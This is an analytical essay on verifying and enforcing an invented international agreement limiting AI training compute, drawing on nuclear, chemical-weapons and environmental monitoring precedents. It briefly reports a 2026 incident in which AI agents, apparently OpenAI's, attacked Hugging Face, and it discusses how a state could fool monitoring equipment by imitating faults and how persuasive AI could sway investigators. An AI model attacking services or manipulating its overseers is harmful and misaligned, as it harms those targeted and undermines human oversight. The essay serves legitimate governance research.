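The law encouraged this assumption. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. The sub-postmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. The Ministry of Justice began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025, when it published a call for evidence on how criminal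 courts should treat evidence produced by software.

A treaty should not copy the presumption, but the opposite presumption would also cause problems. The Post Office, as accuser, held the information needed to test its accusation, whereas in the invented agreement most of that information is in the accused state's data centres. If the deciding body presumed that every anomaly was a machine fault until proven otherwise, a violator could protect itself by withholding its records. A better rule would presume nothing about the detector and require each side to disclose the information it holds, including the detector's history of errors.

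Investigators may also read a report closely and still be persuaded by a bad argument. An advanced detector could explain its findings fluently and answer questions about them, which would help people understand a complicated case. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

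Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading an engineer who can examine power records and re-run a computation. The result matters most where the evidence leaves room for judgement, such as on the purpose of a training run. The accused state could also use persuasive AI in its defence, so the body deciding the case might have to choose between two convincing arguments, one of them for a false conclusion.

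### A fault or a violation

Even when investigators agree that something is wrong with a data centre's records, they may not know why. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a record does not match its digital fingerprint, the inspected state may have altered it to hide a forbidden run. But the same mismatch could appear if a cosmic ray changed one bit in a chip's memory, or if the checking software misjudged an unusual case.

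If the deciding body treats every mismatch as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical signs. But if the body accepts technical explanations too readily, a violator can pass off its violations as faults. In the worked example, the detector reports 90% of violations, but if the accused state could explain away half of those reports, a violator would face only a 45% chance of a finding against it. Cankaya also notes that a state could secretly practise attacks on a copy of the monitoring equipment. It could also use the copy to learn what an ordinary breakdown looks like and then imitate one.

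Ordinary breakdowns are common enough that a deliberate interruption could be mistaken for one. The communications network that carries the test-ban stations' data was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%. The CTBTO attributes the gap largely to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Without those sites, availability was 99.6%. An interruption is therefore weak evidence of cheating by itself, although one that began an hour before a suspicious signal at another station would deserve a closer look.

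Investigators may also establish that a forbidden run took place but not who was responsible. A foreign customer might have rented the chips under a false name, or a company might have hidden the run from its own government. Daley points out that developers could distribute a run across several firms or countries, each of which might see only a small part that seems permitted. The invented agreement would have to specify whether a state is responsible for a run it did not order but should have prevented.

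Cankaya proposes two remedies. Before the system enters use, the states should test it to learn which faults commonly cause false alarms. The second remedy is staged disclosure, which continues until investigators can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. Under the invented agreement, the stages might be as follows:

| What the accused state provides | What would suggest a fault | What would suggest a violation |
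|---|---|---|
| The disputed data again, for a check on other machines | The mismatch disappears | The mismatch remains |
| Maintenance records and an account of the chips' work | A recorded breakdown explains the anomaly | The account contradicts the signed records |
| More records from the same weeks, for analysis on isolated computers | All the errors come from one device | Records are missing whenever the chips were busiest |
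| Access for inspectors to the equipment and staff | Inspectors reproduce the fault | Inspectors find undeclared chips or a cable that avoids the monitors |

Most false alarms should end at one of the first two stages, before the accused state has revealed much. The test-ban treaty uses a similar sequence. States should first try to clarify a concern among themselves or through the treaty organisation. Any party may also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 members of the organisation's Executive Council must approve. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods wherever possible, and they need a separate majority vote to drill.

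The treaty also lets a state restrict access to sensitive places to protect its secrets, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it complied, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The invented agreement could include the same duty. If a state refused one stage and offered no adequate substitute, the deciding body could take the refusal into account without treating it as proof of a violation.

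Some anomalies will remain unexplained after the last stage, so the two states also need to agree on how many they will tolerate. Suppose a data centre that complies has a 1% chance each month of an unexplained anomaly, and that these anomalies occur independently. Among 400 such data centres, about two or three would have at least two unexplained anomalies in a given year. Only about once in 12 years would any of the 400 have three or more in the same year. It would therefore be reasonable to presume that something is seriously wrong when a data centre has three in a year.

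Faults are often not independent, because the same badly fitted cable can cause trouble every month. Investigators would need to look for a common cause before drawing any conclusion from the number of anomalies. With a limit of three, a violator also knows it can get away with two anomalies a year. The states could make this allowance less useful by randomly inspecting some data centres that had one or two, or by lowering the limit for anomalies during the heaviest use of the chips.

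### Making the check independent

A second type of sensor can help settle a case that the first leaves open. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion, and radioactive material in the air can show that it was nuclear. But an explosion may release too little gas to detect, and the atmosphere always contains radioactive xenon in widely varying amounts. The European Union has funded work on this background xenon since 2008, and in 2025 the CTBTO ran three mobile measuring systems in Japan to study it.

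For data centres, investigators might compare the network records with readings from an independent power meter. Suppose the meter shows the expected pattern in 80% of forbidden runs and in 10% of false alarms. If one investigator has already judged a case to be a violation, the probability that it is one is 59%. That probability rises to 92% if the meter shows the pattern and falls to 24% if it does not. These figures hold only if the meter is not subject to the errors that misled the detector and the investigator.

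The accused state should be able to answer the report before the deciding body judges it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspected state sees the draft of the inspection report and has 48 hours to comment. The head of the organisation must annex the state's comments to the report. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations, so governments can see that the experts were divided. The accuser and the accused may both take part in the Executive Council's deliberations on the inspection, but they may not vote.

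A hearing works only if the accused can challenge the machine as well as its conclusion. The sub-postmasters had hearings, but most could not examine Horizon. In the invented agreement, the accused state should receive the records behind the accusation, the version of the detector that produced it and the detector's results on seeded tests. Because some of this information could help a violator evade the detector, the joint body could instead let experts from the accused state examine it on a sealed computer, without taking anything away.

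If the Executive Council rejects a request for a test-ban inspection as frivolous or abusive, it may charge the accusing state for the preparations or suspend that state's right to request inspections. Such penalties discourage harassment, but they may also discourage a state with good but incomplete evidence. It would be safer to punish only accusations made in bad faith than to punish every accusation that turns out to be wrong.

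To limit the detector's influence, its report could follow a fixed format that lists the data centre, dates, rule in question, relevant records and an estimated probability. It should also list any evidence that a real violation would normally produce but the detector did not find. Otherwise, investigators could have the same problem as the test-ban analysts, whose software builds an event from the stations that recorded something and ignores the rest. The detector would still select which records to include, so investigators need the right to request others.

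Investigators can reduce automation bias further by reaching their own conclusion before they see the detector's. *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) shows how strongly another person's supposed verdict can affect experts. The researchers gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier, and said that it came from a well-known case of mistaken identity. Only one repeated the earlier judgement. Three said that the prints did not match, and the fifth could not decide. The sample was very small, but most of these experienced professionals contradicted their own work.

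If investigators receive only cases the detector has flagged, they know its verdict as soon as a file arrives. To hide it, the joint body would have to mix in files from data centres that the detector had cleared. With equal numbers of each, the first investigator would examine 104 files a year instead of 52.

Keeping investigators completely blind to the detector's findings is impractical in difficult cases, because the detector may have found a pattern in millions of records that nobody would notice without help. In those cases, investigators could first record a judgement on the selected evidence, then read the detector's explanation and decide whether to change their minds. The deciding body would receive both judgements and could see how often the explanation had changed the result.

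The joint body can also test the investigators by planting reports that it knows to be false. If it planted 20 a year, an investigator with the assumed 5% error rate would wrongly confirm one on average and would have less than a 2% chance of confirming four or more. The investigator who accepts one report in five without examining it would have a 74% chance of confirming four or more. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a conflict, and realistic planted cases would help supply them.

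## How long people take to act on a finding

Even a well-founded finding is of little use if the response comes after the violator has secured the gain. Suppose the detector finds a violation on day *t*. People then need *c* days to check the report, *d* days to decide on a response and *a* days to carry it out. If the violator secures the gain on day *g*, the response is in time only when

*t* + *c* + *d* + *a* < *g*

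The warning time is *g* − *t*, and checking, decision and action all have to fit inside it.

Suppose one state in the invented agreement starts a forbidden training run that will take 90 days, and the detector finds it on day 20. Investigators check the report in 10 days, the deciding body takes 30 days to choose a response, and governments need another 14 to carry it out and get the run stopped. The run stops on day 74, 16 days before it would have finished. Extra delays totaling 16 days or more, at one step or across several, would let it finish.

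| Change to the plan | Response complete | Run complete | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 74 | Day 90 | Yes, by 16 days |
| A second investigator takes another 10 days | Day 84 | Day 90 | Yes, by 6 days |
| The deciding body takes 60 days instead of 30 | Day 104 | Day 90 | No |
| The detector misses the run at one monthly review and finds it at the next, on day 50 | Day 104 | Day 90 | No |
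| The violator uses a quarter more chips | Day 74 | Day 72 | No |

The detector reviews each data centre once a month, so if it misses the run in one review, detection is delayed by a month, which is longer than the whole margin. The violator can also shorten the run, because the agreement limits the total amount of computation but not its speed. With a quarter more chips, it could do 90 days' work in 72. Shortening the run would help the violator unless the extra chips led the detector to find it sooner.

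An undeclared run becomes a violation only when it passes the limit, and the example assumes it does so by day 20. A 90-day run that ends up 10% over the limit passes it on about day 82. That leaves people eight days, which is too short to stop the run, although such a small excess would gain the violator little. The states could require a declaration before any large run begins, as in Daley's example agreement, but they would then have to show from an unfinished run how large the violator meant it to be.

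Stopping the run on day 74 would not undo the training already done. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the violator would still have a model with 82% of its planned training. A complete response would include finding and deleting those copies, which may be much harder than switching off the chips.

### How the nuclear inspectorate reaches a finding

The 30-day decision time is an assumption, and the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests it is very optimistic. The agency checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the procedure.

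Inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own measurements, satellite images and information from other governments. If something does not match, the state can first explain it. Inspectors report serious discrepancies to the Director General, who takes them to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and calls on it to comply. It can then report the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The agency can suspend technical assistance and membership privileges, but it cannot physically stop a state from diverting material.

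The agency's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but the standard inspection agreement only permits it to. In practice the Board decides whether and when to report. Findlay (2015) points out in *Proliferation Alert!* that the Board's members have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. He thinks governments prefer to keep the definition vague because they know that others could use the same procedure against them. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports, and have left that judgement to the Board.

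### Findings and sanctions since 1991

Up to 2020, the Board had dealt with breaches by eight states. It considered the breaches by Egypt and South Korea serious but did not report them to the Council. The table covers the other six states and lists Iran twice.

| Case | First evidence | Board's finding | First UN sanctions in response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | May–June 1991, in the first inspections after the Gulf War | 18 July 1991 | Sanctions over the invasion of Kuwait had applied since August 1990 | Inspectors dismantled the weapons programme; the United States invaded in 2003 |
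| Romania | May 1992, when a new government reported its predecessor's experiments | June 1992, without a resolution | None | Resolved |
| North Korea | 1992, in the first inspections under its agreement | 1 April 1993 | October 2006, after its first nuclear test | It has nuclear weapons |
| Libya | December 2003, when Libya renounced its programme | March 2004 | None | Libya gave up the programme |
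| Iran, first finding | 2002, in public reports of undeclared sites | 24 September 2005 | December 2006 | An agreement in 2015 suspended the sanctions |
| Syria | April 2008, in American intelligence on a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007 | June 2011 | None | The Council took no action |
| Iran, second finding | 2019, the start of the failures that the Board cited | 12 June 2025 | None reported by the end of November 2026 | Inspectors have no access to the bombed sites |

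Findlay counts findings of non-compliance against all six states. UNIDIR leaves out Romania and Libya, because the Board accepted that they had corrected the problem and it informed the Council only "for information purposes".

Both of those cases reached the Board within about three months of the first evidence, but both states had come forward themselves. The process took far longer when a state resisted. The first sanctions on Iran came 15 months after the Board's finding and more than four years after the first public reports. Sanctions on North Korea came 13 and a half years after the finding. The worked example allows 44 days for decision and action together.

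Better detection would have done little to shorten these intervals. Within months of receiving North Korea's first declaration, inspectors noticed that it did not match their measurements. The agency gave the government several chances that autumn to explain, then asked for a special inspection. The government refused, and the Board made its finding the following April. This was quick compared with the other contested cases, and almost all the later delay came after the inspectors had done their work.

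Governments were less idle than the dates of sanctions suggest, because sanctions are only one possible response. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the North's plutonium reactors in exchange for new ones of a different type, and the agency monitored the freeze until 2002. European governments were negotiating with Iran for much of the time between the first inspections and the 2005 finding. But evidence can be lost during a delay. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the used fuel from a reactor without letting inspectors make their standard checks. The Board concluded that this prevented the agency from working out the reactor's history and whether North Korea had diverted any material.

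*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, which sets out the same procedure in five steps, criticises the Board for treating Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently and so setting bad precedents. Findlay defends much of the flexibility. He writes that none of the cases followed the straightforward path in the Statute, and that the process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic", especially when the evidence is suspicious but not damning.

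However, the invented agreement could at least require the deciding body to vote by a fixed day, while leaving it free to vote either way. States have accepted deadlines for checking a suspicion. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on a request for an on-site inspection, and the inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. The treaty sets no deadline for punishing a violation, though.

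### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation duties, citing its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities (Reuters, *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. According to Murphy (2026), also of Reuters, the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, in a separate resolution. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026, but Reuters reported it on the day the Board made it, a year earlier.

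The vote in September was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Eight states abstained, and one did not vote because it had not paid its dues. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Older UN sanctions had returned in 2025 by a separate route, but the two countries deny the legitimacy of the committee that oversees those sanctions. Their position has effectively blocked the committee's work, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

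By the time the case reached the Council, the inspectors knew less than they had when the Board made its finding. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% purity, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. His inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since June 2025.

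At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said Iran had told it that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor from 12 to 15 September but have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the war. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

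A war began during the 15 months between the finding and the report, so the delay only partly reflects how slowly the Board works. Individual states can act faster than the Board, and Israel and the United States did so within days. Their attacks damaged the facilities but also ended the inspections that could have established where the uranium was.

### Two AI incidents in 2026

AI incidents also vary in how long it takes to discover who was responsible and to inform a government. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the agents had probably been its own. Another incident, in June, involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not receive a report until 12 weeks later.

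Neither incident broke a treaty, but both are relevant to the timing condition. A week is fast for attribution, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, so the attribution came too late to stop it. OpenAI was also investigating its own systems and held the records itself. A state that had broken an agreement would hold the same kind of records but have a strong reason not to disclose them.

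If news of the 90-day training run took 12 weeks to reach the deciding body, it would arrive on day 84. People would have six days for work that takes 54. This is another reason for the detector to report directly to both states.

### More possible violators, longer queues

How quickly the deciding body acts depends on how many reports it has to handle, and that number may grow. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI system, so an agreement has to lower its compute limit to keep covering the same capabilities. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this trend and define the enforcement breaking point as the compute limit, or an equivalent measure, at which a policy for securing compliance stops working.

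They expect two kinds of policy to remain fairly effective as the limit falls. Governments can track new chips from a handful of factories, and inspectors can monitor each chip in a declared data centre, though both become more expensive as more actors become able to break the agreement. The search for hidden data centres fails first. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

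The figure of 10,000 chips rests on one analysis of public satellite images, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if somebody is, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

They do not examine what happens after a detection, but the estimates they cite give an idea of how a lower size limit would affect a deciding body. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a lower limit brought ten times as many data centres under the invented agreement and error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise about 480 false alarms a year instead of 48, and the deciding body would receive nine or ten reports a week.

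A much smaller increase could break the timing condition. Suppose two teams of investigators share the 52 reports a year, and each check takes one team 10 days on average, with some much quicker and others much slower. If reports arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 days before a team starts on a new one. The response to the 90-day run would then finish on day 84 instead of day 74. With a quarter more reports, the average wait would rise to about 36 days, and the violator would complete the run first.

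The wait grows so sharply because the teams would be busy almost 90% of the time and could not catch up after a month with many findings. A third team would cut the wait to about three days. All three teams would then be idle about 40% of the time, which a finance ministry may regard as waste, but a quick response depends on that spare time. Seeded tests also add to the load. If testers staged 60 violations a year and the investigators treated them as real, two teams could never keep up.

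### Which violations leave enough time

People can act in time on a violation that takes years to benefit the violator. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defence did not allow one. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), American governments demanded for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle it. The Soviet government eventually gave in, and the radar never went into operation. A response this slow would also be fast enough for a chip factory or an enrichment plant that was still under construction.

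The Krasnoyarsk dispute was the only one of the four cases Koch and colleagues studied that ended peacefully. The others concerned German rearmament after 1919, Iraq and North Korea. They chose cases that ran for years because they wanted to follow how violators and enforcers changed their behaviour, so the study doesn't show how long a typical dispute lasts. They also think bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce, which is mildly encouraging for the two states in the worked example. Even so, six years is about 24 times as long as a 90-day training run.

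A delay is also tolerable when the response takes away what the violator gained, or when the gain builds up gradually. If inspectors find a store of undeclared chips a year late, they can still remove it. If a company is selling forbidden computing services, a late order to stop still prevents later sales.

People can stop a long training run if the detector finds it in the first few weeks and the deciding body already has its procedures and staff in place, but not if the decision takes as long as it did in any of the contested nuclear cases. They cannot act fast enough to stop a cyberattack that lasts three days or the theft of a finished model, which a thief may copy in hours. To prevent such violations, they must rely on security beforehand and on whatever fear of later punishment the agreement creates.

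Daley says a system that detects a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips to supply evidence during training and inspectors to be able to challenge a suspicious run quickly. This is feasible in principle for a large run, which needs chips, power and coordination for months before the model is finished.

Information that comes too late to stop a run may still be useful, depending on what the agreement is for. Daley's proposal is for two rivals that both keep developing AI but want to avoid surprises. The gain from cheating is a lead that the other side cannot make up. A report on day 95 could still be in time if the rival could start its own run and catch up before that lead became decisive. It would be too late if a small lead could produce a lasting monopoly. The proposal assumes that neither state expects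 this, and Daley admits that a state that expected to win such a race would have no reason to join.

### What delay buys

People who worry about escalation may prefer a slow process, because a hasty penalty after a false alarm could lead the accused state to expel inspectors or begin a run of its own. The accuser would then take that response as proof that it was right. In the worked example, 20 days would be enough for two independent checks, which together would spare nearly every innocent data centre.

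The most famous example of a person acting quickly on a finding is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few and reported a malfunction within minutes. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the satellites. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war, which Petrov was able to prevent despite having very little time.

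Iraq is a better example of the difference that months can make. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away and left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. The occupying forces found no stockpiles of the weapons that the American and British governments had said were there. Longer inspections might have shown this without a war, although Koch and colleagues point out that full information about Iraq's violations emerged only as a result of the invasion, whose toll they call "enormous".

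These examples support taking time to check a report, which is different from letting it wait. A report does not become more accurate by sitting in a queue for 36 days. The inspectors' evidence on Iran also did not improve during the 15 months before the Board took the matter to the Council, because the inspectors had lost access to the main sites. Waiting can give diplomats time to negotiate, as it did in 1994, but a violator can use that time to complete the violation.

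When even one check would take too long, states must either act on unchecked reports or fail to act in time. In the worked example, acting on every report is worthwhile only if stopping one violation does more good than 13 wrongful responses do harm. That is hard to imagine if the response is an air strike on a data centre, but it may well be true if the response is a one-day pause in a computing job.

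## Whether a violator expects people to act

Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state from breaking an agreement unless the state fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He was writing for RAND, an American research organisation, when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and argued mostly about how to detect hidden ones. He took the argument further in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and later headed the American government's arms control agency.

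Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé's article. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop them for the sake of other policies. He also distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, for example when the injured state resumes its own nuclear tests. A violator that expects nothing worse has little to lose, since it gains if undetected and is back where it started if caught. Punitive measures, such as a large military build-up, go further. They deter better but also hurt the punisher, which has to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race. To be deterred, a violator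 therefore has to believe that the injured state will accept the extra spending and risk.

By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and many treaties had their own bodies for handling violations. Yet Roberts concluded that the problem of handling them had "changed hardly at all". He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the violating state. Other governments often hold back because the violation does not threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violation.

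Governments may also find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, its case left room for doubt and failed to convince its allies. A report from a rival's AI would be even easier to dismiss. Evidence that governments can check removes that excuse, but not their reluctance to act.

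Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, called enforcement the principal weakness of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, because enforcement depends on consensus in the UN Security Council. *Enforcement* (2022), a book chapter on the same regime, examines why governments punish some violators and overlook others. No formal mechanism obliges anyone to punish, so each government decides for itself. The chapter argues that governments consider how likely punishment is to change the violator's behaviour and how much harm the violation will do if it continues. They look for signs of both in the violator's wider policies, such as which related agreements it has joined. A state considering cheating can use the same signs to estimate its chance of being punished.

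### When the threat of punishment is enough

Suppose a state would gain *G* from a violation and lose *C* from the penalty. Let *d* now be the probability that the detector reports the violation and people confirm it, and *r* the probability that they then act. Let *t* be the probability that their action comes in time to deny the gain.

A state that cheats can expect to gain *G*, minus what a response would cost it. A response comes with probability *d* × *r*. It always costs the state *C*, and with probability *t* it also takes away *G*. The expected result of cheating is therefore

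*G* − *d* × *r* × (*C* + *tG*)

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means that

*d* × *r* × (*C* + *tG*) > *G*

In the worked example, *d* is 0.81, the share of violations that the detector reports and two investigators confirm. Suppose the penalty is three times the violator's gain. If the response always comes too late, people must act on more than 1 ÷ (0.81 × 3), or 41%, of confirmed violations. If it always comes in time, the violator loses its gain as well, and the required share falls to 1 ÷ (0.81 × 4), or 31%. The table gives the required share for other penalties.

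| Penalty, apart from losing the gain | Response always too late | Response always in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Equal to the gain | Cannot deter | 62% |
| Three times the gain | 41% | 31% |
| Ten times the gain | 12% | 11% |

The first row corresponds to Iklé's restorative measures. If a violator can at worst lose what it gained, and has any chance of keeping it, cheating is worth trying.

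Better detection cannot make up for a weak response. If people act on only 25% of confirmed violations, a late penalty of three times the gain amounts to an expected penalty of 0.75*G* even with perfect detection, so the violator still expects to come out ahead. If the response also always came in time, the violator would just break even. Replacing the detector in the worked example with a perfect one would lower the share of confirmed violations that people must act on only from 41% to 33%.

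A harsher penalty may not help either, because it usually puts a greater burden on the punisher and so makes a response less likely. Suppose a state raises the threatened penalty from three to six times the gain, and the violator's estimate of *r* falls from 45% to 20%. The expected penalty from a late response falls from about 1.09*G* to 0.97*G*, which is less than the gain, so the threat is no longer sufficient.

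Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of *r*, so a government that is ready to punish but looks hesitant may fail to deter. The two sides can also disagree about *G* and *C*. An accuser may think a ban on chip sales would be ruinous, while the violator expects to make its own chips within two years. Attitudes to risk also affect the decision. A cautious government may comply even when cheating would benefit it on average, and leaders who expect to lose a war or be overthrown may cheat even when they are very unlikely to succeed.

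The condition also assumes that compliant states escape punishment. With two investigators this is nearly true, because they confirm only about one false alarm every eight years. If the deciding body punished every flag, each state would receive about 24 wrongful penalties a year however well it behaved. If the first of these penalties were expulsion from the agreement, compliance would give a state almost no protection.

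### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the United States threatened military strikes. According to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), Syria averted the strikes by joining the OPCW under American and Russian pressure and surrendering the arsenal it declared, though it did not declare everything. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that President Bashar al-Assad's government listed 26 locations and that the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100.

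Both parts of this outcome fit the condition. The threatened strikes seemed likely and would have been damaging, so the government gave up weapons that others already knew about or would probably find. It kept some of those it could hope to hide, for which *d* was low.

The Syrian government also kept using chemical weapons. Joint UN-OPCW investigators attributed several attacks to it, including the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, can veto Security Council resolutions. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed one that would have imposed sanctions, and in April Russia vetoed another about Khan Shaykhun. By the end of the year, Russian vetoes had also ended the joint investigation. An ally with a veto could therefore make both future findings and a response to existing ones less likely.

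No state has a veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted to have its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any member before. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the sanction as largely symbolic. If the harm to the government from losing its vote was a tenth of what it gained from the attacks, even a certain and immediate suspension could not have deterred it.

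Some governments did more on their own. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within days of the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, it struck again with Britain and France. The Douma attack suggests that Assad's government had found the consequences of the first strike bearable, or had not expected another.

Little changed until rebels overthrew Assad in 2024. The new government let inspectors into undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July it restored Syria's voting rights. This fits Roberts's observation about changes of regime. The suspension did give the OPCW something to offer the new government in return for cooperation, but the American decision to take Syria off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, announced on 8 July, was probably worth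 much more.

Syria is an extreme case, because a government fighting for survival may value a weapon far more than a government at peace would. But Syria had to rely on another state to veto Security Council resolutions against it. If one of the two states in the invented agreement were a permanent member of the Council, it could veto a resolution against itself. The other state would then have to impose any serious penalty, alone or with its allies.

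### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Evidence from outside arms control better shows what detection achieves when people regularly act on it. Since 2004 a Brazilian system called DETER has used satellite images to find newly cleared forest in the Amazon and send alerts to the environmental police. Officers can then go to the site, fine the people responsible, seize their equipment and forbid them to use the land.

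The effect of such policing is hard to measure because the police go where clearing is worst, so a simple comparison could make it look as if officers caused deforestation. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. The satellites could not see through clouds, so places under heavy cloud produced fewer alerts and the police imposed fewer fines there. After accounting for rainfall and temperature, which can affect clearing directly, the researchers could treat cloud cover as a roughly random reduction in enforcement. Deforestation rose where clouds had reduced enforcement. They concluded that monitoring and policing together had substantially curbed deforestation, with no sign of harm to farm production.

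The study measures alerts and enforcement together, so it does not show what alerts would achieve if nobody acted on them. Later events give some indication. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, the satellites kept sending alerts while his government weakened the environmental police. In 2021 deforestation reached its highest level in 15 years. It fell after his successor restored enforcement in 2023. Other things changed too, including the prices farmers could get, but detection had not become worse.

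Speed probably mattered in the Amazon as well. Offenders in Brazil often avoid paying environmental fines, but officers who arrive while the clearing is under way can take away the bulldozers. This raises *t* in the condition and imposes a penalty that no later appeal can postpone. A treaty's deciding body would rarely have such an advantage. The Brazilian police act under national law against people who are far weaker than the state and cannot veto a fine.

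### Methane alerts that mostly go unanswered

The Methane Alert and Response System is closer to a treaty detector, because an international body sends the alerts and cannot make anyone act on them. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched it in 2023 to find large leaks of methane, a gas that causes about a third of current global warming. Its AI models search data from more than 30 satellite instruments for plumes. Analysts check every plume the software flags before UNEP notifies the government and the company concerned.

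The software detects methane plumes well. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that it lets analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data and had picked out 80–85% of confirmed plumes before experts reviewed them. The other 15–20% must have been found another way, so people still do more than check the software's findings.

Most UNEP methane alerts get no response. S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, by which time UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts. UNEP (2026) put the rate at 13% in June 2026, when it had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries. UNEP counts a response when someone investigates an alert and sends information back, even if the leak continues. Martin Krause, a senior UNEP official, said in July that "the challenge is no longer finding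 emissions but acting on them".

The latest figures come from the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's announcement of 12 November, reports confirmed reductions at 46 sources in 13 countries. Thirteen countries now respond to at least 80% of their alerts, up from ten in June, and nine respond to all of them. UNEP wants countries to reach 80% by 2030 but did not announce a new worldwide rate.

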